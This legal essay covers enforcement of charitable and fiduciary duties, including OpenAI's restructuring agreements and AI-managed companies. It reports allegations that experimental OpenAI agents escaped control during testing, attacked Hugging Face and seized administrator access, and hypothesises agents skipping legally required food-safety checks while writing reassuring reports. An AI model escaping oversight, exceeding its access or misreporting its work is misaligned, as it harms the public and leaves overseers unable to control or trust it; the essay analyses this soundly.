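Lott and her colleagues, from the Urban Institute, Columbia Law School and two attorneys general's offices, did the first systematic study of state charity regulators. They analyzed the laws of 56 jurisdictions (the states, the District of Columbia and five territories). They also surveyed 61 offices, 92 percent of which replied, and interviewed officials at 39 of them. They collected the data in 2013 and 2014 and promised the offices confidentiality, so the published results do not show how any particular state was doing.

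About 355 people, including lawyers, accountants, investigators and support staff, oversaw charities in the 48 jurisdictions that reported their staffing.

| Full-time staff or equivalent | Jurisdictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 15 | 31% |
| 1 to 2.9 | 10 | 21% |
| 3 to 4.9 | 7 | 15% |
| 5 to 9.9 | 7 | 15% |
| 10 or more | 9 | 19% |

A little over half the jurisdictions had fewer than three full-time employees for the job. The jurisdictions in the first four rows had at most about 148 people in total, assuming each had the most staff its row allows, so the nine largest staffs had at least 207, or 58 percent of the national total. Those nine states had enough staff to regulate charities seriously, while the fifteen smallest had only part of one person's time.

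Lott and colleagues compared these 355 people with about a million charities, or roughly 2,800 for each employee. Someone working 2,000 hours a year could spend about 43 minutes on each charity, with no time left for the fundraisers and charitable trusts that these offices also oversee. By 2022, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) counted nearly 1.5 million charities, which would be more than 4,000 for each employee if staffing had stayed the same. The staffing figures are more than a decade old, so the true ratio could be higher or lower.

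More staff would not help much if regulators did not know which charities to investigate. Only 60 percent of the jurisdictions that answered required charities to register, and many of those exempted religious organizations, schools or hospitals. Twenty-two states required charities to file independently audited accounts, usually only those above a certain income. The smallest offices seldom kept a database of charities. They depend on complaints, news reports and the tax return that most larger charities file with the IRS. That return would show the clinic's total income, but probably not that it no longer treated patients for free.

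### What the offices do with their time

When Lott and her colleagues asked officials about their most common areas of enforcement, 62 percent named fundraising abuses, such as callers who lie about where donations go. Thirty-six percent named trust enforcement, and the same share named governance, which covers boards that serve their own interests or fail to supervise the chief executive. A charity that raises money honestly and then drifts from its purpose falls into the categories that officials named less often.

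Most offices prefer to settle cases quietly. Nearly all write to charities about violations, 88 percent obtain settlement agreements, and 85 percent resolve cases informally. Seventy-nine percent seek injunctions, and about half obtain court orders to dissolve charities. These figures show which methods an office uses but not how often, so an office that has sought one injunction in five years counts the same as one that seeks them every month.

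Attorneys general have good reasons to work quietly. A public accusation can frighten off donors and hurt the people the charity serves, and a letter costs far less than a lawsuit. But outsiders then can't tell an office that solves problems discreetly from one that ignores them. Lott and her colleagues concluded that state regulators do more than people in the charitable sector assume. Two members of the team had worked for the attorneys general of New York and California, so they knew the work well but were not neutral judges of it.

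It isn't clear how much difference staffing makes. The 2016 report found no statistical relationship between an office's size and its use of most kinds of enforcement, although larger offices were more likely to bring criminal cases and seek restitution. In *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more than others?*, Adelstein and Boris used the same survey to calculate each state's staff per charity. States that split the job between two offices, usually the attorney general's and the secretary of state's, had more staff per charity on average and used a wider variety of actions against charities that broke registration rules. Adelstein and Boris said the evidence was preliminary and did not measure how much enforcement took place.

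### Does politics decide who gets sued?

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and many attorneys general later run for governor. An official with a small staff and a future election has a reason to prefer cases that voters will notice. Three well-known cases suggest that attorneys general do favor such cases, but the claims held up better in some than in others.

The Hershey case looks worst for the attorney general. Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, created a trust to run a school for orphans in Hershey, Pennsylvania. In 2002 the trust still controlled the Hershey company, and more than half of its money was in the company's stock. Trustees are normally supposed to diversify their investments, and the trustees said the attorney general's own office had urged them to do so. That July, the public learned that they planned to sell the company. Many people in the town feared that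 a buyer would close the factories.

Mike Fisher, the attorney general, was running for governor in an election he later lost. He asked a court to stop the sale and won a preliminary injunction in September. The trustees then turned down an offer of about $12.5 billion from Wrigley, the chewing gum company, and most of them later left the board under an agreement with Fisher's office.

*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) estimates that the intervention cost the trust roughly $850 million, based on Hershey's share price movements adjusted for the rest of the market. The shares had jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the sale and fell to $65 after the trustees abandoned it. The loss may not have affected the school, since the trust already had about $5 billion for some 1,200 students. Fisher could also argue that Milton Hershey had meant the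 school, the town and the company to stay together. But the attorney general is supposed to represent a charity's beneficiaries, in this case needy children, and his suit most benefited factory workers and their neighbors, who could vote.

New York had a stronger case against the Donald J. Trump Foundation. Barbara Underwood, then the attorney general, sued in June 2018, when Trump was president. She alleged that the foundation had paid to settle legal claims against his businesses, bought a $10,000 portrait of him, and let his 2016 campaign control a fundraiser for veterans. Its board had not met since 1999. The foundation agreed that December to dissolve under court supervision, and in November 2019 a judge ordered Trump to pay $2 million to charity for breaching his fiduciary duty. The state had asked for $2.8 million, but the judge took into account that the money from the fundraiser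 had eventually reached veterans' groups.

Trump called the case an attack by New York Democrats on a foundation that had given away more than it took in. Underwood was finishing another attorney general's term and did not run for election, which weakens that charge against her. Letitia James, who won the office that year and finished the case, had campaigned on promises to investigate him. The critics are probably right that a foundation of this size would have attracted little attention if Trump had not run for president. A Washington Post reporter uncovered much of the evidence during his campaign. But Trump accepted many of the facts in the settlement, so the politics that prompted the investigation don't explain its findings.

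James also sued the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group chartered in New York in 1871. As a candidate in 2018, she had called it a terrorist organization. In August 2020 she accused its leaders of spending members' money on private flights, holidays and favors for friends, and asked the court to dissolve the NRA. The legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union, which disagrees with the NRA on guns, argued that dissolution would go too far.

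Justice Joel Cohen agreed on that point and dismissed the claims for dissolution in March 2022, because the alleged wrongs had mainly hurt the NRA and its members and the state could remedy them in less drastic ways. He let the rest of the case continue, and a few months later he rejected the NRA's claim that the investigation was unlawful retaliation for its views. In February 2024 a jury found that Wayne LaPierre, the NRA's longtime leader, had cost the organization $5.4 million, of which he still owed about $4.4 million. Cohen later barred him from paid work for the NRA for ten years but refused to appoint a monitor.

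Because these cases are famous, they are weak evidence about the ordinary work of these offices. They suggest, though, that politics has more influence over which charities get an attorney general's attention than over who wins. A judge refused when James asked for too much, but judges can do nothing about a strong case that an attorney general never brings. Attorneys general have little political reason to pursue an obscure clinic, since doing so brings them neither publicity nor votes.

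### The OpenAI agreements

In December 2024 OpenAI, a well-known nonprofit, proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, in which the nonprofit would hold a stake but no longer have control. Because OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit with its headquarters and assets in California, both states' attorneys general could object. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened her review that October, and Rob Bonta of California was conducting his own.

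Others could only ask the attorneys general to act. The Los Angeles Times article *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025) reported that more than 50 nonprofits, foundations and labor groups had petitioned Bonta to investigate. They argued that the plan would hand the benefits of AI to "a handful of corporate investors and high-level employees". OpenAI answered that it was strengthening the nonprofit, not selling it. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen later urged both officials to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake, saying that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

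The attorneys general had more leverage than the law alone gave them, because delay was expensive for OpenAI. It was raising $40 billion in a round led by SoftBank, which could reduce its investment if OpenAI had not changed its structure by the end of 2025. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. Musk's lawsuit and the public campaign were also pressing OpenAI to drop the plan, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the attorneys general.

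They also used the review to press OpenAI on the safety of its products. In September 2025 they wrote to the company about the suicide of a California teenager and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, both linked to conversations with ChatGPT (The San Francisco Standard, *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety*, 2025). Bonta said it was up to OpenAI how to make the product safer, but that his office cared about the outcome.

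On October 27, 2025, the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Its main terms are these:

- The nonprofit appoints the public benefit corporation's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not investors' money. On other subjects they balance the two in the usual way.
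- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require changes, including a halt to the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, and within a year at least one more director must do the same.
- Members of another of the nonprofit's committees are available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior managers of the corporation every quarter.
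- The nonprofit gives 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in the corporation's control or mission, a reduction in its own power to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California.

Jennings secured similar commitments on control, the mission and the safety committee in return for formally stating that she did not object. Her office had hired an investment bank, Moelis, to analyze the deal. California's memorandum lets the attorney general hire experts to review any change that requires notice, and it requires the nonprofit to reimburse his reasonable costs. This is a sensible way to deal with the staff shortage, since few charity offices could value a company like OpenAI on their own.

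The protections have gaps. The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. Giving them up would probably count as a change of control and require notice to the attorney general, but he could not veto it. If he objected, he would have 21 days to negotiate or go to court. The committee's clearest power is over releases, but the models that caused OpenAI's worst safety incident in 2026 were experimental and still in testing. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, so it could have demanded better precautions, but only if it had known that the existing ones were failing.

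The promise to keep both headquarters in California is also odd in an agreement about a charity. The memorandum mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy. According to Jennings's office, the nonprofit's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", and the location of its offices does not matter to most of them. Bonta's interest in California jobs did not obviously harm these beneficiaries, whereas Fisher's interest in Pennsylvania jobs may have harmed the Hershey school. But in both cases an official who was supposed to speak for a charity's beneficiaries also looked after his own state's economy.

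### Who can enforce the agreements?

Only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to the California memorandum, and they have agreed to take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum gives no rights to donors, employees, users or the groups that petitioned Bonta. If OpenAI broke a promise, they would still have to ask the attorney general to act.

The public benefit corporation isn't a party to the memorandum either, though many of the promises concern it. If its managers ignored the safety committee, the nonprofit could replace its directors or enforce a separate contract that gives the committee its power over safety decisions. The nonprofit's board would then be dismissing or suing a board with nearly the same members. The lawyer who signed the memorandum for the nonprofit was deputy general counsel of its for-profit operating company.

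Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that the information OpenAI provided was accurate and complete, and he reserved all his other rights. Both sides must consent in writing to end the memorandum. It sets no penalty for a breach, so a judge would have to choose the remedy. The natural choice would be an order to comply, because the harm from a missed meeting, for example, would be almost impossible to measure in dollars.

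### What happened in the first year

In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General's Office claimed that the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose and put safety first. Outsiders will find this hard to check. The memorandum requires OpenAI to publish a report on its mission at least once a year, but it does not require either side to disclose what they discuss in their meetings or whether the safety committee has ever halted a release.

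One promise with a deadline was easy to check, and OpenAI kept it about six weeks early. On September 9, 2026, it appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on AI safety, only to the nonprofit's board.

In October, campaigners who had complained to Bonta in May published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements on control of the company but not their intent. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the corporation's board, including two finance executives who joined in July 2026. This overlap is a fair reason to worry about whether the nonprofit can act independently. But Bonta's agreement required only two directors who serve the nonprofit alone, so the complaint is about the terms he accepted.

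The campaigners were harsher about safety, writing that OpenAI had dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement and dissolved four safety teams over about two years, the last shortly before the July incident. Contrary to their claim, the memorandum does not oblige the nonprofit to staff and fund its safety committee properly, though it does oblige the corporation to supply staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs. Rewording the mission statement would not by itself breach the memorandum, which protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Their complaint about the dissolved teams is stronger as an argument about the memorandum's spirit than about its text.

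The campaigners' most serious allegations concern loyalty. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares. The campaigners put Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. Such deals can be lawful if they were fair or properly approved, and an attorney general could use a subpoena to find out whether they were. According to the campaigners, ten state attorneys general instead wrote to the federal Securities and Exchange Commission, asking it to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sold shares to the public.

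In May, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to check whether the nonprofit was keeping its commitments and whether OpenAI's structure provided independent oversight. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, a coalition member, said in an Economic Security Project release that Bonta needed to "step in and revisit his agreement". Bonta took OpenAI to court six months later over a different issue.

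### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the public benefit corporation in San Francisco Superior Court, the same court that would hear a dispute over the memorandum. The case is about AI agents that got out of OpenAI's control while it was testing them.

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state alleges that OpenAI had removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in an insecure environment and missed earlier signs that agents had escaped,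 while telling the public that it kept them under strict control.

The complaint also mentions intrusions into code databases, public websites and foreign government systems that held health information. In one incident, agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own critical systems. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that this is the company's own count of incidents and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

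Bonta had opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. He now says OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation, handing over "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI had also promised, in the 2025 memorandum, to give his office timely information about its operations before their regular meetings. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office invited anyone with relevant information to come forward. If he is right, an attorney general with one of the largest staffs in the country, a subpoena and a signed agreement got little more than a member of the public could have found.

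OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office, and would continue to do so. No court has ruled on any of the state's claims.

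### A suit against a charity, but not under charity law

The complaint makes claims under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The caption cites only the statutes for those two claims, and neither statute concerns charities. California is not suing OpenAI's directors for breaching their duties to the nonprofit or asking the court to enforce a charitable trust.

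Bonta has not explained that choice, but it has clear advantages. To prove a breach of fiduciary duty, he would probably have to overcome the business judgment rule, while a nuisance claim lets him focus on what the agents did and how much danger they caused. The unfair competition claim also lets him seek civil penalties and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct.

The two routes send money in opposite directions. If an attorney general wins a charity case, the directors usually pay the charity. Here the nonprofit is a defendant, so any penalties against it would come out of money meant for its mission. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would be trivial for OpenAI:

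80 incidents × $2,500 × 2 defendants = $400,000

A judge might instead count each customer whom OpenAI misled. With a million misled customers, the same formula would produce $5 billion, half of it from the nonprofit. A court has some discretion over the count, so the amount is hard to predict. Court-ordered changes to how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than any penalty.

Other states have made the same choice. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes an earlier suit over harm to ChatGPT's users, with ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective products and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's Office also named the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant, though none of the claims is about the Foundation's duties as a charity. By November at least eight states had sued OpenAI over its chatbot. Consumer protection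 law fits those cases better than charity law, since a teenager harmed by a chatbot is a customer and not the beneficiary of a trust. It also suits how many offices are organized, because 14 of the jurisdictions that Lott and her colleagues studied housed their charity regulators in the consumer protection division.

Bonta also had reasons not to sue OpenAI. AI companies attracted about $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, the Los Angeles Times reports, and roughly half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to budget projections, the boom helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. His decision to sue is some evidence that attorneys general don't only bring politically comfortable cases, although public alarm about AI had made this one popular by then.

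California's attorney general could still bring a charity enforcement case. The 2025 memorandum reserved his rights, and under the state's ten-year limit he or his successors would have until 2036 to sue over anything OpenAI's directors did in 2026.

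## Could anyone enforce these duties against an organization run by AI?

Shareholders of a Delaware corporation run by AI agents could sue its human directors, but they would probably lose unless the directors had knowingly done something wrong. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, 2026). The suit against Alphabet's directors is in a California federal court and has barely begun. Predictions about AI-run companies are therefore based on cases about human managers, and a judge might draw different conclusions from them.

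### Who would the defendant be?

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it has no money of its own to pay damages. It also cannot sit on a Delaware board, because every director must be a natural person. In 2014 a venture capital firm said it had appointed a program called Vital to its board, but Vital only advised on investments in drugs for age-related diseases and had no vote. Business Law Today notes that a Delaware corporation could not have given it a seat.

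The duties therefore stay with human directors, however little they decide. Business Law Today warns boards not to hand their essential management functions to AI, but a company can come close to doing so without anyone voting for it. If AI agents set prices, choose suppliers and write the board's papers, the directors may spend their meetings approving what the agents have already arranged. Rhee's *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* takes the stricter view that nothing should run a business unless the law can impose duties on it and hold it to account.

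Officers owe fiduciary duties too, but a company run by AI agents may have few officers. The company might also have a contract claim against the firm that supplied the AI. That claim belongs to the company, so the same board would decide whether to bring it.

Limited liability companies (LLCs) have looser rules. In Delaware, another company can manage an LLC, and the LLC's operating agreement, the contract that governs it, can waive all fiduciary duties but not the basic contractual duty of good faith and fair dealing. An AI-run LLC with such an agreement may have no fiduciary duties for anyone to enforce.

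### Companies with no human in charge

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that software can control an LLC that has no human members. A founder forms an LLC, signs an operating agreement that requires the LLC to follow a particular program's directions, and then resigns as its only member. Bayern explains in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019) that the LLC can still own property, make contracts and go to court, so the program has something very close to legal personhood.

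The resignation is the weak point, because a Delaware LLC with no members ordinarily dissolves unless someone joins within 90 days or another period that the agreement allows. Bayern's second design avoids this problem. The founder forms two LLCs with identical agreements, makes each a member of the other, and leaves both. Each company then has a member, but no human belongs to either. Nobody inside such a company could enforce fiduciary duties, because the only member with standing to bring a derivative suit is another company that follows the same program.

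LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, agreed that the loophole exists and thought it dangerous. He predicted that companies run by algorithms would do best in crime, terrorism and other antisocial activity, where they have the greatest advantage over companies that humans control. *Algorithmic Entities* traces the danger to four features of company law:

- Algorithms can lawfully control most types of company in most countries.
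- A company can easily move from one legal system to another.
- Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register.
- Governments compete for registrations, which makes it hard for any one of them to act alone.

Other critics expected judges to find some way to stop Bayern's companies, out of fear that robots would take over or because law exists to serve humans. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern replied that these objections do not change what the statutes allow. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who studied those statutes, rejected the memberless design but accepted that two companies owning each other might have the same effect. LoPucki's prediction about crime remains speculative. His point about registration matters more for enforcement, because a plaintiff who cannot tell who controls a company does not know whether there is a human to sue.

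Courts have faced a similar problem with decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which run on blockchain software and let token holders vote on decisions. Andrew Samuels sued after he lost money on tokens in Lido DAO, which provides a service to holders of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Lido had raised its first capital mainly from three investment firms, according to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*. In November 2024 a federal judge in California let Samuels pursue his claim that Lido was a general partnership and that these firms were partners in it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) notes that the judge relied on allegations that the firms had helped to manage Lido or intended to, and did not require formal partnership documents.

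Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* describes two earlier cases. In one, another federal judge in California thought that token holders in bZx DAO could be partners. In the other, a federal regulator won a default judgment against bZx DAO's successor, Ooki DAO, because nobody came to court to defend it.

Partners are personally liable for a partnership's debts and owe each other fiduciary duties, so these rulings give plaintiffs someone to sue. But the rulings only help if plaintiffs can find humans or firms who took part. The judge in the Lido case defined a partnership as an association of "two or more persons" who carry on a business together, The Defiant reports. Bayern's paired companies might meet that definition, since a company counts as a person in partnership law. But a plaintiff who won would find no human behind them. The plaintiffs in the DAO cases were investors, users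 and a regulator, and none of them was trying to hold the organization to its purpose.

### Delaware's bill for AI-managed companies

Delaware may soon allow companies that are openly managed by AI. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a bill drafted in June, would create "artificial intelligence companies." Delaware's secretary of state and the head of Norm Ai, a software company that helped develop the plan, presented it in Fortune (2026) in July. Fasken expects the legislature to take up the proposal when it returns in January 2027 (*AI In The Boardroom E5*, 2026).

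Each company would have an AI agent as its manager and a single member, a person or a business, that would owe the company duties of loyalty and care. If the member breached those duties, the obvious plaintiff would be the company itself, and its AI manager would direct any lawsuit. But because the member chooses that manager and may change its structure and training, the manager seems unlikely to sue the member.

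The state would have much stronger power over a company that drifted from its authorized purpose. An official could order the company to dissolve if he had reasonable grounds to believe it was acting outside that purpose, and he would not have to prove bad faith. A member would also lose its own protection from liability if it let the company do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the purpose. Plaintiffs could meet this standard far more easily than the one for oversight claims. The member could amend the stated purpose, but the company would still have to stay within what the state had approved.

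Under a bill Argentina's government proposed in 2026, a company run by AI would not need shareholders, but a human would have to answer for its debts, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* adds that a human administrator would have to oversee its operations. Creditors would have someone to pursue, but if the company had no shareholders, nobody could bring a derivative suit against the administrator.

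### Seven directors and a strategy nobody chose

Most companies that use AI agents will probably remain ordinary corporations with human boards. Suppose Northfield, a listed Delaware company with an exculpation clause, stores frozen food for supermarkets. Shareholders bought it for its steady dividend of $60 million a year. Its seven directors tell a group of AI agents to strengthen the company's position, and the agents set prices, sign leases and write the board's quarterly reports. Over four years they open 60 warehouses, each too small to need a board vote. Debt rises from $100 million to $900 million, the dividend disappears, and the shares fall from $40 to $28. With 50 million shares, the shareholders lose $600 million:

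50 million × ($40 − $28) = $600 million

No director sold shares or took any money. The reports were accurate and showed rising revenue, full warehouses and debts paid on time, and the directors discussed them at every meeting. But no report compared what the new warehouses earned with what Northfield paid to borrow for them.

The harm fell on Northfield, so the claim is derivative. A shareholder who has not first demanded that the board sue must show that at least four of the seven directors could not judge such a demand impartially. None of the directors received a personal benefit, and none faces a substantial likelihood of liability, because the exculpation clause covers carelessness. Nobody else benefited or faces liability either, so no director can be too close to someone who did. Relying on the agents for information does not make a director partial, since an agent can neither profit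 nor owe damages. The shareholder therefore cannot show that any of the seven directors is unable to judge the demand impartially.

An oversight claim would not help her. The board had a reporting system and used it, and no warning reached the directors. These facts are far from the "sustained or systematic failure" that *Caremark* requires, as quoted in *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box*. Borrowing too much to expand is also the kind of business risk that Delaware judges have declined to judge in hindsight.

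Much of the recent writing on AI and boards concerns section 141(e) of Delaware's corporate code, which protects directors who rely in good faith on records and reports. The section does not mention software. *AI In The C-Suite* (2026) examines how it applies when directors rely on AI. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a board that leaves oversight to an AI system and never reconsiders that decision may be only weakly protected. Whether section 141(e) applies hardly matters for Northfield, because without it the directors would at worst have been grossly careless, and the exculpation clause would still free them from damages.

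The shareholder could avoid the demand requirement by claiming that the board had abdicated its authority, as the plaintiff did in *Grimes v. Donald*. That plaintiff lost because the court regarded an informed decision to delegate as a business judgment. Northfield's directors could switch the agents off at any meeting, so a judge would probably reach the same result. The argument would be stronger if the board had signed a long contract that it could not end, or if nobody at the company still knew how to run it without the agents.

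The owners' preference for dividends would not help much either. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Meta shareholder argued that directors should consider the wider interests of investors who also own many other companies. The Court of Chancery rejected this in 2024 and held that directors' duties concern the value of their own company. This seems to mean that directors do not have to run a company to meet its investors' portfolio goals, such as a regular income.

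A demand letter might do more good than a lawsuit. By sending one, the shareholder would give up the argument that a demand would be futile, but the directors could no longer say they hadn't known about the problem. If the agents were doing something unlawful, another shareholder might later cite the letter as a warning that the board ignored.

### Changing the facts

Suppose one director earns $300,000 a year as a consultant to the firm that supplies the agents, and the firm's fees grow with Northfield. She has a reason to favor growth, so she may well count toward futility. But she is only one of seven directors, so the judge would dismiss the whole suit, including the claim against her. Potter Anderson's *2025 Year in Review* notes that since 2025, section 144 has defined the "material relationship" that can disqualify a director. The heightened presumption might also protect her, because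 the board could have found her independent under stock exchange rules that mainly cover her ties to Northfield, not to its suppliers.

Such conflicts may become common. According to a memo described in The D&O Diary (2026), people who know enough about AI to advise a board tend to come from the technology industry, and may have investments in AI or relationships with suppliers. The memo also identified a risk that other directors would defer to the expert. The other six directors might then follow the one who has a conflict, but she would still count as only one conflicted director.

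Suppose nobody has a conflict, but in the second year an agent logged that the new warehouses earned 4 percent a year while Northfield borrowed at 7 percent. If no director saw the entry, the suit still fails, because bad faith depends on what the directors themselves knew. Delaware's draft bill would presume that an AI manager and its company know whatever the AI holds or can work out, but it does not extend that presumption to the member.

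If the warning did reach the board and four directors ignored it, the shareholder would have a better case but would probably still lose, because a poor return on investment is a business risk, not a breach of law. As in the second Boeing case, the directors could also point to reports that managers were working on the problem. AI agents can easily write a reassuring report after every warning.

The result changes if the directors knew that the agents were breaking the law. Suppose the agents saved money by skipping temperature checks that food safety rules require, and four directors read about it and did nothing because the company was growing. That is bad faith by a majority of the seven directors, so the court would excuse demand and the suit could proceed. If only three directors had done this, the suit would fail.

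The outcome is harder to predict if the agents skipped the checks and no director found out. The shareholder would have to argue, as in *Marchand*, that the board made no effort to monitor food safety, and the directors would answer that the agents were monitoring it. A guest post on The D&O Diary (2026) argues that the duty of oversight applies to AI once a company uses it to manage material risks. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, judges would want to know whether the directors tried to understand what the system did and had someone validate and review it. Northfield's board would have a weak defense if the agents that ran the warehouses also wrote the only safety reports and nobody checked them. But Northfield's board did get a report every quarter, whereas Blue Bell's allegedly had no regular discussion of food safety.

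### Could a shareholder see the agents' logs?

The best evidence about Northfield would be in the agents' logs, which record what they did and sometimes why. Delaware's list of records that shareholders can inspect does not include such logs, but an entry would qualify if the agents copied it into a paper for a board vote. If an AI system transcribed a meeting and nobody wrote minutes, the transcript could also count as the functional equivalent of minutes.

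For any other log, the shareholder would need clear and convincing evidence that the specific record was essential. This might be slightly easier to show than for emails, because a company can hardly deny that its software keeps logs. The shareholder would still have to explain why the board's papers were not enough. A log is not an email, but a company in Texas could argue that messages between agents are similar enough for the state's email exclusion to apply.

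The company may also have deleted the logs. It generally has to preserve evidence only once it expects a lawsuit, which in a case of slow drift could be years after the important decisions. Delaware's draft bill would require an AI-managed company's records, including everything the AI takes in or produces, to be kept for at least two years after the company's test ends. State officials could demand these records, but the public could not.

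### Could a committee investigate with the same AI?

If the shareholder got past the demand requirement because four directors had knowingly tolerated the skipped checks, Northfield could appoint a special litigation committee. The logs might contain millions of entries, so the committee would probably need AI to search them. The company's own agents would have the most information about the files.

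Delaware courts do not appear to have ruled on whether a committee may use the AI it is investigating. The cases on committees' independence concern people. But the company must also prove that the investigation was reasonable, which would be hard if the agents had chosen which of their own records the committee read. A different model from the same supplier might not solve the problem, since the supplier could be liable to Northfield. A cautious committee would use an unrelated system and have people check a sample of the records it left out.

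A shareholder who opposed the committee's motion could use her limited discovery to ask what instructions the committee gave the AI and which entries the AI set aside. But the shareholders in the Baker Hughes case found real flaws in a one-man investigation and still lost. Judges may be just as tolerant of a committee that used an imperfect tool in good faith.

### When does the time to sue run out?

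In Delaware a shareholder generally has three years to bring a fiduciary claim, but slow drift makes it hard to say when that period starts. Northfield's agents signed 60 leases, none of which was obviously the wrong one, but its published accounts showed the rising debt from the first year. A judge might decide that those accounts should have prompted the shareholder to investigate, much as Musk's early suspicions about OpenAI counted against him.

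A continuing failure to act is easier to sue over than a completed deal. In 2022, in a derivative suit over AmerisourceBergen's opioid sales, the Court of Chancery treated claims over the board's failure to respond to warnings as accruing for as long as the failure lasted. So if Northfield's directors ignored the skipped temperature checks for five years, a shareholder could still sue over the last three.

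That reasoning does not help against directors who have already left the board, because their failure to act ended when they did.

### Standing, information and incentive in six kinds of organization

The table shows who could enforce fiduciary duties in each kind of organization if AI agents caused it to drift. It assumes Delaware law, except for the charity, where the rules vary by state.

| Organization | Standing | Information | Incentive |
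|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company | Any shareholder at the time of the wrong, if demand is futile | Minutes and board papers, but rarely logs | Almost none for small holders, and enough for their lawyers only if the loss is large |
| Founder-controlled company | Minority shareholders, under the same tests | The same, plus whatever the founder tells them | The founder can stop the drift without suing, while the minority depends on lawyers |
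| Wholly owned company | The parent, or creditors if the company is insolvent | Everything, if the parent asks | Strong, but the parent would usually replace the board instead |
| Public benefit corporation | Holders of 2 percent, or of $2 million in stock if listed, for the duty to balance | The same as other companies, plus a report every two years | Weak, because winning may lower the value of their shares |
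| Charity | The attorney general, other directors, and sometimes members, donors or people with a special interest | Subpoenas for the attorney general, and little for outsiders | Few staff and little political reward for the attorney general |
| Memberless company | No member could bring a derivative suit | Only what a lawsuit or subpoena uncovers | Injured outsiders want compensation, not fidelity to a purpose |

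A wholly owned company is the safest of the six because one owner has all the votes and information and bears all the losses. But the owner has to notice the drift, and a parent that is also run by agents may not. The parent's shareholders can then sometimes sue on the subsidiary's behalf, but they must overcome the demand requirement at both companies.

In a founder-controlled company, enforcement depends on whether the founder likes what the agents are doing. If Northfield's founder held 60 percent of the votes and preferred size to dividends, the other shareholders could not replace the board. Nor could they show that demand on the board was futile merely because he had elected the directors. A controlling shareholder owes fiduciary duties but is no longer liable for damages for carelessness. A founder whose shares fall along with everyone else's has gained nothing that would make him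 disloyal.

### Reasons for optimism

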